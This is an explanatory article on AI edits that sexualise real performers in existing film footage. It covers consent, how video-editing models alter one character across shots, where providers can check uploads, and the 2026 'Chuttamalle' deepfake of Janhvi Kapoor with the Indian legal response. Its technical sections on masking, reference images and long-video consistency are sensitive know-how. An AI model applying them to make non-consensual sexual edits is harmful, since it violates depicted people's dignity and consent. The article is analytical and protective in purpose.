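# Sexualised AI edits of characters in existing video: cases, harms and safeguards

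## What it means to sexualise a character in existing footage

A sexualised edit is an AI alteration of existing footage that adds nudity, sexual activity or sexual emphasis that nobody filmed or drew. The footage may come from a feature film, a television programme, a music video or a cartoon. Someone gives the clip to a generative video model, a program trained on large amounts of video to produce new video. The model regenerates one figure and leaves the set, the other people and often the soundtrack unchanged. The result can pass for an unused version of the scene by the original makers.

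Sexualised edits range from explicit to suggestive. An explicit edit shows nudity or sexual activity. A suggestive edit shows neither, but changes a body shape, a pose or a neckline so that the scene focuses on the person's body. Much of the field's vocabulary was developed to describe nakedness and fits suggestive edits badly. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda led by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "nudification" for techniques that remove or alter clothing in otherwise benign imagery of a person. That definition covers a lowered neckline but not a fuller figure under the same dress or a different walk, though the person on screen may object to both of those. Suggestive edits are probably also harder to spot, since nothing in them would look out of place in an ordinary film.

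### Generated scenes, face swaps and undressed photographs

People tend to call all sexual fakes "deepfakes", but the word is too broad to be much help here. According to *Deepfake Ban and Regulating DeepFakes for Image Recognition Technology* (Zolynski, 2025), the European Union's AI Act applies the term to AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events. The term also covers three other practices, which differ from a sexualised edit in what the user starts with.

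A text-to-video model generates a whole scene from a user's description, without existing footage. Asia IP's *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt, Val Kilmer and AI* gives a non-sexual example, a fight between Cruise and Pitt generated by ByteDance's model Seedance 2.0 without either actor's consent. When such a video is sexual, it can be unclear whether the figure is a particular person. Mai and colleagues note that a fully synthetic video may reproduce someone's face only in part, and that existing guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be. This doubt mostly disappears with video inpainting, which regenerates a chosen region of each frame and keeps the rest, because the output can retain the person's real likeness (the face, body or voice by which others recognise someone). In an edited film scene, the face is often left unaltered.

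A face swap onto pornography starts with footage of someone else. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) describes an early case, in which someone used an algorithm to paste a film star's face onto another woman's body in an existing pornographic video. Cole wrote that "it's barely her own face". A sexualised edit starts with a scene the actor did play. It keeps her face, her voice and her fellow actors, but changes what her body looks like or does.

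The most familiar practice is undressing the person in a single photograph. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites offering this for pictures of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. A photograph has no movement, voice or story around it. Users can now turn one into a short video, and Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, quote a Reddit user who expected that a picture from Instagram could become a fairly realistic sex video in ten minutes. The model invents the movement in such a video, whereas in existing footage the altered body has to follow movement that is already there, from frame to frame and, in a longer scene, from shot to shot. Most sexual AI video is shorter than such a scene. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification content on the message board 4chan, found that most videos clustered at around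 five to eight seconds, which is about the length of one shot.

### Who is in the footage

A character's name and history in a film or drama series are invented, but the face and body on screen belong to a real actor. Hiding the face does not necessarily hide the actor's identity. Mai and colleagues list skin marks, vein patterns and tattoos as features that forensic researchers use to identify people, though they note that it is unclear how reliable these remain in synthetic images. Viewers who recognise the costume or set can identify the actor more easily, by looking up the cast.

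News reports, documentaries, reality shows and police recordings include people who are not playing a character. Some signed a release form, but others, such as a suspect whose arrest a camera crew filmed, may have had little say in the filming. Viewers expect this footage to show what happened, so a sexualised edit amounts to a false report about a real event. The term "depicted person" covers any real, identifiable person in the footage, whether or not they are acting.

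Sexualising a character who exists only as a drawing or computer model can still involve a real person, even though the character cannot suffer humiliation. University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* contrasts Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" with no human behind the performance, with two older kinds of artificial character, computer-generated figures that take their movements from a performer and animated figures voiced by a human actor. If an edit of an animated film keeps the original voice, it puts a real person's voice into a sexual scene. Norwood is also connected to real people, because the system behind her learned from the performances of hundreds of actors who neither agreed to it nor received payment. That connection is weaker, though, and it would be a stretch to say that an edit of Norwood depicts any of them.

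The law makes roughly the same distinction for adults. According to Mai and colleagues, intimate-image offences require a real, identifiable person, so they do not cover purely fictional adults. However, some definitions of child sexual abuse material include wholly synthetic depictions in which no real child appears.

### Why a role complicates consent

An edit that sexualises a character in a film scene also affects the actor. Nobody thinks worse of an actor for committing a murder on screen, because audiences know the killing is pretended. But an actor who plays a nude scene has really undressed in front of a crew and agreed to let strangers watch. A viewer who mistakes an explicit edit for the original therefore comes away with a false belief about something the performer did at work, and knowing that the story is fiction doesn't correct it.

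Viewers have a strong tendency to credit performers with whatever appears on screen. This led to a much milder dispute over the film *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used an AI tool to perfect the Hungarian dialogue. The University of Melbourne's *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?* reports that the director was quick to insist that the performances were the actors' own, while commentators asked whether AI-refined acting should be eligible for awards. The dispute arose because the film's editor had discussed the tool publicly. Someone who posts a sexualised edit has no reason to disclose the use of AI, so viewers attribute the scene to a performer who never played it.

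A performer agrees only to a script and particular scenes, sometimes with conditions about what the camera may show. The French law firm DDG, writing about people who allow the video app Sora 2 to use their likeness, notes that French courts interpret such consent strictly, limiting it to the specific uses agreed. The same reasoning ought to apply to a role, so that agreeing to film a kiss does not mean agreeing to a sexual scene that a stranger adds later.

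Earlier nudity does not settle the matter either, although people who make such edits may think it does. In 2026 the Norwegian company Multiformat used generative AI to turn photographs from a 1976 erotic magazine into short films with movement and sound. Landymore reports the angry reaction in *Fury Explodes at Short Films Using AI to Make Erotica of Women*, including the objection that the women had not consented to this. The objectors did not think that posing for erotic photographs meant consenting to a film half a century later. An actor who has played one nude scene is in much the same position when an edit adds another.

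### An authorised case: "The Unknown"

Film productions use related techniques themselves, sometimes for intimate scenes. In *The Unknown* (2026), by the French director Arthur Harari, a photographer wakes up in the body of a woman he has spent a night with, played by Léa Seydoux. In one scene Seydoux appears to kiss herself, which one actor could not have performed for the camera in a single take. At the Marrakech film festival in November 2026, moments after saying that he had never used AI in his creative work, Harari said the team "had to use a deepfake tool" for that scene. He added that a person had programmed and controlled it, according to Inquisitr's *Arthur Harari explains deepfake use in Léa Seydoux scene* (2026).

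Seydoux's position was very different from that of an actor who discovers an edit online. The scene grew out of the film's premise. In the press kit from the distributor Pathé, Harari says he wanted to make unimaginable situations real, including inhabiting another body, making love with oneself and watching oneself die. Seydoux also made decisions about how her body would appear. She had given birth three months before the shoot, and when Harari wondered whether to postpone, she ruled out a delay.

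The clearest account of what she agreed to is about another scene, in which her character examines her naked body with a small mirror. Harari said in the Festival de Cannes' *Body switch, identity, and male gaze* that the crew filmed nothing she did not want to do and that she controlled the mirror herself. He showed her the material during editing because they had agreed that she "needed to approve everything" and could reject anything she did not want to show. He called it "a kind of co-direction".

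That agreement seems to have covered the kiss too, but this is an inference from the word "everything" and from how odd it would be for an actor to have a veto over a mirror scene but not over a synthetic double of herself. Harari's remarks in Marrakech were about the tool and the person running it, and the presence of a human operator is not evidence of consent, since every sexualised edit has one too. The right to see the result and refuse it before anyone else saw it protected Seydoux in the mirror scene.

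Zolynski, a professor of private law in Paris, distinguishes digital "replicas", which imitate a person, from digital "forgeries", which are counterfeits. By this distinction, the second Seydoux is a replica, in a story that openly calls for two of her. A sexualised edit that circulates as a real film scene is a forgery of both the performance and the person. Performers cannot always give permission themselves, and in some productions others have given it for them. Asia IP describes a film in which Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, appears through archive footage and generative AI with the approval of his estate and his daughter.

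### From face swaps to written instructions

Sexual fakes are older than AI, since skilled Photoshop users could always put one person's head on another's body. Amateurs became able to fake video in 2017. According to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University, a Reddit forum opened on 2 November that year for pornographic clips onto which users had mapped the faces of female celebrities. It soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made their own clips. By mid-January 2018 they had a user-friendly application for making them, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. In 2022 image generators began to turn typed sentences into nearly photographic pictures, and Kamachee and colleagues see video models crossing a similar threshold in 2025. Typed requests could also be used to edit existing pictures. From 2025 users of the social network X could reply to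 other people's photographs and ask its chatbot Grok to put the women and girls in them into bikinis or transparent clothing. Some video models now accept a clip and a written instruction in the same way, so altering a film scene no longer requires the skills of an effects artist.

### The models behind the edits

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into images or video. Developers train them by adding varying amounts of random noise to real pictures and adjusting the model until it can estimate what was added. The trained model can then start from pure noise and repeatedly subtract a little of what it estimates to be noise until a clear, new picture remains. Because the training pictures came with captions, a written description can guide every step. Video models process many frames together, which keeps a face or a coat from changing between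 frames.

In inpainting, the model regenerates only part of the picture and fits it to its surroundings. A mask marks which part to regenerate, and a reference image can show how it should look. When the model replaces a dressed body with a naked one, it has no information about what was under the clothes. It composes a plausible body from patterns in its training data, so an explicit edit reveals nothing about the performer's body, even if it appears to.

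Who can stop such an edit depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted tool runs on the computers of its provider, the company or group that develops the model or offers it to users. Every request passes through those computers, so the provider can refuse it or block the finished video. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own computer. Its developers can count downloads and may ask for contact details first, but Mai and colleagues observe that developers cannot see what anyone makes with the model after that.

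Two image generators from 2022 show how much it can matter whether a developer releases a model's weights. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered its training data, and screened both requests and results. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights, a licence and a filter for sexual content. The licence and filter did little to prevent misuse, and modified versions of the model became effective tools for making such images. The two models also differed in their training data. Stable Diffusion had learned from web data that contained a good deal of pornography, so a better-filtered open model might have done less damage.

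The two arrangements can also overlap. Many undressing applications are hosted services built on open-weight models. Their operators see every request, but their business is to fulfil those requests.

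## How a video editing model alters one character across many shots

To turn a character's grey coat red throughout a film scene, a video editing model has to find the coat in every frame, redraw it so that it moves with the wearer, and leave everything else unchanged. *Vorch-IR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that replaces one or two people in a video with different people who make the same movements, and can also replace the background. Alibaba's VACE (2025) is a general editing model that can repaint a marked area, while ByteDance's OmniInsert (2025) adds a new person or object to existing footage.

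Changing a costume is in some ways easier than Vorch-IR's task, because the actor's own face stays in place. Vorch-IR's ability to keep a new face consistent is only indirect evidence of how well a model would do the same with a new coat.

### What the model receives

All three systems start from an existing clip. Wang and colleagues call it the driving video because it determines where each person stands, how they walk and how the camera follows them.

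The model also needs an input that marks what to change. *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask that gives every pixel of every frame a value of 1 (repaint) or 0 (keep). Multiplying the frames by the mask produces a video of the coat alone, and multiplying them by one minus the mask produces a video of everything else. The network receives the two videos separately, which improved its training in tests. The user doesn't have to draw the mask frame by frame. In *AVID* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues), an earlier system for video inpainting, the user marks an object once and tracking software follows it through the clip.

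Vorch-IR and OmniInsert need no mask from the user. Vorch-IR takes a written instruction, for example to replace the person on the left with the one in the first reference image. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives the instruction, the reference images and up to five frames from the clip. Its output lets the video model match each reference image to the right person. Working without a mask is easier for the user but gives less control over where the edit stops.

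### How noise becomes a red coat

The model works on a compressed version of the video, called a latent. During training, developers mix the finished video that the model should learn to produce with random noise:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x + σ·ε

Here x is the latent of the finished video, ε is random noise of the same size, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of noise. At σ = 0 the mixture is the finished video, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict the direction from the video to the noise, which is ε − x. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

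L = E ‖ v_θ(x_σ, σ, D, R, u) − (ε − x) ‖²

where v_θ is the network's prediction and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. D is the driving video, R the reference images and u the instruction. These three are the conditions, and they stay free of noise. The double bars and the square measure the size of the error, and E averages it over many videos, noise samples and values of σ.

When someone uses the trained model, it starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction at each step. The driving video determines where the sleeve is in each frame, the reference image supplies its colour and cloth, and the instruction specifies whose sleeve it is. A decoder then turns the finished latent into video frames.

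AVID follows an older version of the same idea, in which the network predicts the noise itself. The network receives the mask, the text and the video with the masked area blanked out. AVID can also use outlines from the original footage, with adjustable strength. Strong outlines suit an edit that turns a coat into glossy red leather, because the folds should stay where they were. They work badly for replacing one thing with another. When Zhang and colleagues swapped a panda for a raccoon, strong outlines produced a raccoon in the shape of a panda.

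*OmniInsert* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a bias in this kind of training. Copying the background is much easier than drawing a convincing new figure, and a small figure contributes little to the average error, so a model can score well even if it draws the figure poorly. *OmniInsert* adds a second term that measures error only within the figure's area. Without it, similarity to the reference image fell from 0.745 to 0.657 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

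Training also requires pairs of videos that differ only in the edit, but hardly anyone films the same scene twice with different people making identical movements. Wang and colleagues made such pairs by altering the people in the first frame of a real clip, then using another model to animate the altered frame with the original movement. They discarded results that failed an automatic check. This produced 15,571 clips, or about 13 hours of video. For part of their data, Chen and colleagues erased a person or object from real footage so that the model could learn to put it back. Their main training set had about a million samples.

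### Leaving the rest of the frame alone

A mask allows software to combine new and old material directly:

z = m·z_generated + (1 − m)·z_source

In this formula, z is the latent of the combined frame, z_generated is the model's version, z_source is the original, and m is the mask value at each position. On the coat, m is 1, so only the generated version remains, while a street sign behind the actor stays as it was because m is 0 there. A softened edge with m = 0.5 mixes the two equally. Zhang and colleagues trace this blending to an image-editing method called Blended Latent Diffusion. If the software blends during denoising, it first adds matching noise to the source.

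The blend preserves the rest of the frame only where the mask is accurate. If the mask misses the coat's hem, the hem stays grey, and if it includes a passer-by's hand, the model redraws the hand. Even a perfect mask of the coat would leave its reflection in a shop window unchanged.

Without a mask, Vorch-IR cannot reuse the original pixels in this way. It regenerates the whole frame, using the driving video as a guide, so the street should look the same but may differ slightly. On XDance, a second set of test videos, it preserved backgrounds less faithfully than the best competing systems.

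### Why a reference image keeps a character recognisable

A model that edits two shots separately from the words "red coat" may produce a long woollen coat in one and a short raincoat in the other, since both fit the description. A reference image prevents much of this variation because both edits take the collar, the buttons and the shade of red from the same picture.

Vorch-IR does this through self-attention, a calculation that compares each small patch of the new video with every patch of the driving video and the reference images, and draws most heavily on the most relevant ones. The driving video lines up with the output frame by frame, but the reference images do not have to, so a collar photographed from the front can guide the drawing of one seen from the side.

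A picture of the front of a coat doesn't show the back, though, so the model has to invent the back and may do so differently in each shot. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that VACE cannot fully maintain identity when it works from reference images. They attribute this to training with too little data and computing power.

### From seconds to minutes

Wang and colleagues trained Vorch-IR on clips of at most eight seconds, about 91% of which lasted between two and four seconds. The system processes longer videos in eight-second windows, each overlapping the next by two seconds, so a one-minute scene needs ten windows. Frames in an overlap receive two predictions, and the system fades gradually from the earlier window's prediction to the later one's. It does this at every denoising step and then updates the whole video together.

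The usual alternative is to generate the video in pieces, each continuing from the last frames of the one before. If the coat comes out slightly too dark in the first piece, the second piece starts from the darker coat, and the error can grow. Vorch-IR instead uses the original footage and the same reference images for every window.

Editing a video in overlapping pieces does not by itself stop a character from changing. Zhang and colleagues trained AVID on 16 frames at a time. When they edited two pieces separately, the new object changed abruptly at the join. Overlapping the pieces removed the jump, but a red Mini Cooper still darkened gradually over 32 frames. They reduced this drift by basing every frame partly on the middle frame of the video, although too much of this caused visible defects. Vorch-IR's shared reference images ought to steady a character in a similar way. Wang and colleagues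 support their minute-long results with examples on the project's website, while their published scores compare systems on the simpler task of replacing one person.

### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues compared Vorch-IR with four other systems. The table sets its results beside the best competing score on five measures.

| Measure | Vorch-IR | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject stays the same through the video (higher is better) | 0.9096 | 0.9002 (HunyuanCustom) |
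| Background stays the same through the video (higher is better) | 0.9332 | 0.9328 (HunyuanCustom) |
| Similarity to the reference image (higher is better) | 0.5613 | 0.5470 (SCAIL-2) |
| Freedom from flicker (higher is better) | 0.9680 | 0.9781 (HunyuanCustom) |
| Error in body pose (lower is better) | 0.0976 | 0.0614 (Wan-Animate) |

Vorch-IR is strongest at giving the new person the right appearance. It is weaker on flicker (small unwanted changes between frames), and it copies the original pose less exactly than Wan-Animate. Several of these gaps are tiny, and the lead on background is too small to mean much.

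Human judges preferred Vorch-IR more clearly. On whether the person kept the right identity, 77.0% of judgments favoured Vorch-IR over Wan-Animate and 11.5% favoured Wan-Animate. Against SCAIL-2, 42.3% favoured Vorch-IR and 19.2% favoured SCAIL-2, with the rest ties. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/26, apart from rounding, so each comparison probably rests on only 26 judgments.

Jiang and colleagues collected 240 videos to evaluate VACE, about twenty for each task. In inpainting, the smaller version of VACE had a better automatic average than ProPainter, an existing program for removing objects (72.05% against 70.15%), but human raters slightly preferred ProPainter (3.11 against 3.00 out of five). *EasyV2V* (2025) later reported better mask-guided editing than the larger version of VACE, with a simpler way of feeding in the mask.

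Chen and colleagues compared OmniInsert with two commercial products, Pika-Pro and Kling, on 120 videos of about five seconds each. Thirty volunteers judged 40 sets of results and chose OmniInsert as the best overall 68.34% of the time, against 23.08% for Kling. Kling reproduced faces more closely, scoring 0.539 to OmniInsert's 0.488, but Chen and colleagues say it tended to paste the reference in without fitting it to the scene.

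Each team built its own test set, which may favour its own system. None of the three teams reports a score for whether a character still looks the same after a cut, even though films contain many cuts.

### Cuts, obstacles and drifting identity

When a video cuts from a wide shot to a close-up, the camera angle, lighting and size of the figure can all change from one frame to the next. Wang and colleagues removed cuts from their training clips, so Vorch-IR wasn't trained on them.

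Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *MSEditor* that small errors can go unnoticed as they build up over a continuous shot, then become noticeable when the video cuts to the next one. Length adds to the problem because the widely used video model Wan2.1 handles 81 frames at a time, and software that splits a longer scene into separate pieces passes no information between them. Automatic masking can also fail at cuts, losing a person it found in the previous shot or picking out a figure in a painting on the wall. Feng and colleagues trained their own system to recognise one person from different angles, using 3,400 recordings that each show the same subject from ten viewpoints. They report that it preserves identity better than methods designed for single shots.

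A piece of video may also not contain the character. In *Thinking on Shots*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of adding a hat to a dog that appears only in the last ten seconds of a one-minute video. If the software applies the instruction to every piece, the model may invent a dog at the beginning. Their system divides the video at its cuts and skips shots in which it does not find the dog. They tested it on 25 videos of about a minute each, whereas most earlier work dealt with single shots of under 15 seconds.

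Generated films also have trouble keeping a character consistent across shots. *MSBench* (2026), a test of multi-shot video generation from November, includes a scene in which a woman's face changes between shots while her clothes stay much the same. An editor working on real footage can avoid this by keeping the original face, but has no original to refer to for an added item such as a new coat.

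Occlusion, where something passes in front of the figure, is difficult even within one shot. When the actor walks behind a lamp post, the model has to keep the post in front of the coat and then show the same coat on the other side. Chen and colleagues show failures in which solid objects pass through each other and colours shift slightly from the source video. These faults remained after the team had trained OmniInsert on human preferences to reduce them, and the team saw the same problems in competing products.

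### A 42-minute episode

Small failure rates add up over a long programme. A 42-minute television episode at 24 frames a second has 60,480 frames, or about 747 windows of 81 frames. Suppose that the character appears throughout and that each window comes out clean 99% of the time, independently of the others. That rate is an assumption, since none of these papers measures one. The chance that every window is clean is then

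0.99^747 ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%.

On average, seven or eight windows would contain a fault, and someone would have to find them. For a 50% chance of a flawless episode, the model would have to edit each window correctly about 99.9% of the time. The calculation also leaves out the overlaps, which add more windows, and whether the coat matches from one window to the next.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. OmniInsert needs about 90 seconds on eight data-centre processors to generate 121 frames. At that speed a whole episode would take around twelve and a half hours.

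Software can do some of the checking. In Wu and colleagues' system, a vision-language model inspects each edited shot and can send it back with corrections. But an automatic check can miss a coat that changes shade slowly, and an actor half hidden behind a lamp post is likely to cause trouble on every attempt. Checking therefore remains a large part of the work for a full episode. If the check caught every fault and each attempt were independent, three attempts per window would raise the chance of a clean episode above 99.9%. A single seven-second shot needs only three windows, and at the same success rate per window, all three come out clean on the first attempt 97% of the time.

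### Replacing a dog in a 1976 film

Research papers tend to show a system at its best, so an ordinary user's account is a useful check on them. The University of British Columbia's Allard School of Law published one in December 2025, titled *AI-Generated Content Creation*. The writer wanted to replace the dog in an action sequence from *The Shaggy D.A.* (1976) with a pet cat called Cammy, and had to work in clips of three to five seconds.

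The film was hard to edit because the picture was low in resolution and, in some shots, the dog was a stunt performer in a dog suit, which the tool repeatedly failed to interpret. Even detailed written descriptions did not solve this. A picture of the cat brought the results closer, though the writer still found them "not great". In one attempt the figure lost its shape while sliding down a rope, and in another an unrequested cat monster appeared at the end. The cat was difficult to keep consistent from a single view, and a reference that showed it from several sides helped a good deal.

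The writer finished the sequence and concluded that such work can take considerable skill and judgment. This was one person using one free tool on an unusually difficult clip, and better models would probably have needed fewer attempts. But the faults were similar to those in the research papers, and here too a person had to check every result and decide whether to try again.

### Where a provider can see the material

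The provider of a hosted tool can check uploads and outputs at several points, starting with the source clip, which arrives before the model generates anything. The provider can check who appears in the clip and whether it comes from a known film or programme. The instruction, the reference image and any mask arrive with the clip or soon afterwards. Each input may look harmless on its own, as a film clip or a photograph of a coat would, and the intended edit becomes clear only when the provider considers them together. Vorch-IR's vision-language model already processes sampled frames, references and the instruction jointly, and a provider could run a safety check on the same combination.

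The provider can also check an edit before it is complete. In a system trained like Vorch-IR, subtracting σ times the predicted direction from the current noisy latent gives an estimate of the finished video. Early estimates are blurred, but later ones may be clear enough to justify stopping the job. The provider can check the finished video one last time before the user receives it.

Long edits leave another trace, because the user may have to submit many consecutive clips from the same film. A provider would miss this pattern if it examined each request alone. It also cannot see what happens after download, when the user joins the clips, restores the soundtrack and posts the result elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model cannot check requests at all, and can only limit edits by removing abilities from the model before release.

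## An Indian film song altered into explicit video, October 2026

In early October 2026 an explicit edit of the song "Chuttamalle" spread on Indian social media. The song comes from *Devara: Part 1* (2024), a Telugu-language film starring Jr NTR, one of the best-known actors in Telugu cinema, and Janhvi Kapoor, who works mainly in Hindi films. Ruchita (2026) reports in *Janhvi Kapoor's AI deepfake sparks outrage* that the edit altered Kapoor's appearance. The edit also depicts Jr NTR, who appears in the song with her, but almost all the public statements were about Kapoor.

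### The first week

The clip was probably in circulation by 1 or 2 October, because Kapoor wrote on Sunday 4 October about AI videos she had "dealt with over the last few days". Jr NTR responded on X on 3 October. He threatened legal action against anyone who made or spread the clip and asked his readers not to watch or share it, according to the text in Webindia123's *Disgusting, sick and shameless* (2026). He also urged India's state and national governments to bring in strict rules on the misuse of AI. The actor Vijay Deverakonda reposted the statement that afternoon and called the clip the digital equivalent of sexual assault, according to Prokerala's *Vijay Deverakonda backs Jr NTR's call for laws against misuse of AI* (2026).

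Kapoor published her own statement on Instagram on 4 October. By the next morning, the cyber police in Hyderabad, the centre of the Telugu film industry, had opened a case about an X account. Kumar (2026), in *Hyd Police Book X Account Over Obscene Post Against Actress*, reports that the complaint came from Kailash Sajjan, a lawyer and Congress party politician. Sajjan accused the account's operators of damaging a film actress's dignity and of trying to malign the state's chief minister and spread hatred against the government. Kumar names neither the actress nor the song, but the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi ran a headline the same morning about a case over the altered *Devara* song, so both reports are very likely about the same complaint. If so, the complaint was partly political and came from neither performer.

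Within days, a second fake appeared, an AI-generated photograph of Hyderabad's police commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, making an arrest. Sharma links it to the Kapoor clip in *Hyderabad Police Commissioner Calls Out Jr NTR Fans Over His Fake Image*. By 9 October, Sajjanar had publicly blamed some of Jr NTR's fans and asked the actor to take note. In late November, the city's cyber police arrested two people for impersonation and for circulating obscene photographs, but that case has no known link to the clip.

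None of the statements and reports from that first week identifies the maker or the tool. The police complaint was about an account that posted the material, but the account holder may not have made it. The choice of song doesn't help identify the maker either, since anyone could get footage from a film released two years earlier. It is therefore impossible to say whether a hosted tool's checks failed or the maker used an open-weight model.

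### Agreeing to one performance

Kapoor's statement is mainly an argument about consent. In the text printed in Prokerala's *Janhvi Kapoor reacts to her deepfake video*, she argues that if a woman says yes on five days and no on the sixth, the "no" still counts. She also argues that a woman wearing a miniskirt has not given anyone permission to put a camera under it.

Kapoor agreed to perform one song for one film. In Kapoor's view, each performance needs its own consent, and the makers of the explicit version never asked for it. How far that version departs from the original therefore doesn't matter, although some viewers may feel that an actress who appears in a romantic number has little reason to object to a more sexual version. French courts reach a similar result when they limit consent to the specific uses agreed, but Kapoor starts from the ordinary rules of sexual consent, which most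 people already accept.

The miniskirt example fits less exactly. A camera under a skirt records a woman's real body, whereas an explicit edit shows an invented one, so someone could argue that the clip exposed nothing of Kapoor's. She seems to have allowed for this, since she calls the clip "fictionalised content" and still describes it as "bordering on sexual assault". She objects to the sexual use of her image against her will, and that objection does not depend on whether the body shown is accurate. The argument is convincing for this clip because it used her own performance. It would be harder to apply to a figure that only vaguely resembled her.

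Kapoor's reasoning also differs from that of Jr NTR, the co-star she thanked. He appealed to a culture that worships women as mothers and goddesses, and warned readers that the next victim could be their own mother, sister, wife or daughter. She wrote that telling people to protect their daughters could not be the whole answer. She wanted to change the belief that anyone is entitled to cross another person's boundaries, and she based those boundaries on a woman's own choice, whoever her relatives are.

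### Did the condemnation spread the clip?

The film director Ram Gopal Varma thought the celebrities had made matters worse. Ruchita quotes him as saying that they had only publicised the clip and made "crores and crores of people see the objectionable link" (a crore is ten million).

The mechanism he describes is plausible. Jr NTR named the song in his post, which gave curious readers something to search for, and news outlets repeated the name in their headlines. The fake arrest photograph suggests that the attention also prompted more fakes. But Jr NTR included no link to the clip in his text, and he asked people to stay away from it.

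Varma's numbers are harder to accept. "Crores and crores" is a guess without daily view counts for the clip and its copies from before and after 3 October. Even a steep rise after that date would be hard to interpret, because stars are most likely to speak out when a clip is already spreading fast, and some of the later viewers would have come across it anyway.

Kapoor's thanks to Jr NTR can serve as a reply to Varma's remark, although she posted them the day before Ruchita reported it. She wrote that when a man with millions of admirers condemns something that may not directly concern him, it matters to every woman who has experienced such behaviour. View counts cannot measure that benefit. People who have read the condemnations also know that the clip is fake if they later see it. If everyone famous keeps quiet, the depicted person has to object alone or say nothing.

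Varma may still be right about the size of the audience. More people may have seen the clip while a smaller share of them believed it. Whether that is better overall depends on which harm matters more. Kapoor objected more to the use of her body without consent than to any deception, so each extra viewer harms her, even one who knows the clip is fake.

A performer can reduce that harm by leaving out details that help people find the material. The actress Sunainaa did so later that month when she condemned an AI video of herself without naming it or saying where she had seen it. Varma's objection gives some reason to avoid naming the song, but much less reason to stay silent.

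### Criminal complaints and removal deadlines

Indian police can pursue such a clip under several existing offences. The cyber police relied on Sections 66E and 67A of the Information Technology Act and Section 79 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code since 2024, in the November case about obscene photographs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad* (2026). Section 66E punishes people who capture, publish or transmit an image of someone's private parts without consent. Section 67A covers publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material electronically, and Section 79 covers words, gestures or acts intended to insult a woman's modesty.

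All three provisions could apply to the "Chuttamalle" clip, but none fits it perfectly. A court might doubt that an invented body counts as an image of Kapoor's private parts under Section 66E. Section 67A avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the video shows, not whose body it is. For the same reason, consent is irrelevant under Section 67A, although the lack of it is central to Kapoor's complaint. Section 79 protects only women, so it does not cover Jr NTR.

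A criminal case can target people other than the person who posted a video. Nair's *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row* reports that in July 2026 the same police unit opened a case against the head of Meta in India and several social media users over AI-altered videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The investigation was then at a preliminary stage. Even a successful prosecution usually comes long after a clip has spread, so the person depicted also needs a way to get it removed.

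India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 originally gave platforms 24 hours to act on a complaint from the person shown, or someone acting for them, about sexual images or impersonation, including artificially morphed images. An amendment that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut this to two hours. It also gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to obey a court order or government notice to remove unlawful content. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

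India's very short removal deadlines had already been in force for seven months when Jr NTR called for strict regulation. Their weakness is that the two hours begin only after a complaint, so someone must first find and report each copy, and copies in private chats are especially hard to find. The deadlines also don't help identify who made the video.

### Kapoor's lawsuit and the fan pages

Kapoor had gone to court over other material two months before the clip appeared. Her suit relied on personality rights, a person's rights over the use of their name, face, voice and other recognisable features. Indian courts have developed these rights case by case, without a dedicated statute. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of obscene content on Janhvi Kapoor*, she asked the court to order the removal of pornographic AI content, accounts impersonating her, fake booking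 agencies and chatbots.

In *Janhvi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe and Ors* (2026), where Ashok Kumar and John Doe are placeholder names for unknown defendants, Kapoor's lawyers gave the Delhi High Court a list of 6,884 web addresses. On 11 August, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani found the claims "over-broad" and refused to order the removal of all of them. He ordered the removal of the first 552, about 8% of the list, because they appeared plainly pornographic or sexually vulgar and Kapoor had evidently not given permission. He gave two government authorities three weeks to carry this out, whereas the rules allow a platform two hours after a complaint.

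Bhambhani told the lawyers to sort their list into sexual content, content that made money directly from Kapoor's personality, and content that used her name and likeness to promote goods indirectly. He had doubts about banning the non-sexual material. Fan pages might praise, criticise or make fun of her work, he said at the hearing, and a ban could damage free speech: "Solution may be worse than the problem." He accepted that Kapoor might not misuse such an order but thought others might. He also asked who would hold the rights to a mug if a potter painted her likeness on it, given that the owner of a copyrighted work normally has the right to sell it.

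Meta's lawyer, Varun Pathak, objected that nobody could check 5,000 links and that the law did not prohibit AI-generated pictures as such. Bhambhani warned him not to overstep the role of an intermediary, a company that only carries other people's posts.

For the *Devara* clip, the most important of Kapoor's requests that Bhambhani refused was for a dynamic injunction, an order that extends to new pages as they appear, without a fresh ruling each time. His order covered only the listed addresses, so it did not apply to a clip that surfaced in October. A narrower dynamic order, limited to explicit material showing Kapoor, would have avoided most of the problem with fan pages. But someone would still have had to decide which new pages it covered, and a mistake could have removed lawful speech before any judge had looked at it.

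*Delhi High Court Appoints Amici Curiae In Personality Rights Suit* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that Kapoor's lawyers had identified 1,400 addresses with sexually vulgar content by 3 September. Bhambhani appointed an independent lawyer, Gautam Bhatia, to advise the court. *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together* (Srivastava) reports that Bhambhani then decided to hear Kapoor's suit together with two others from 30 September to settle the scope of personality rights.

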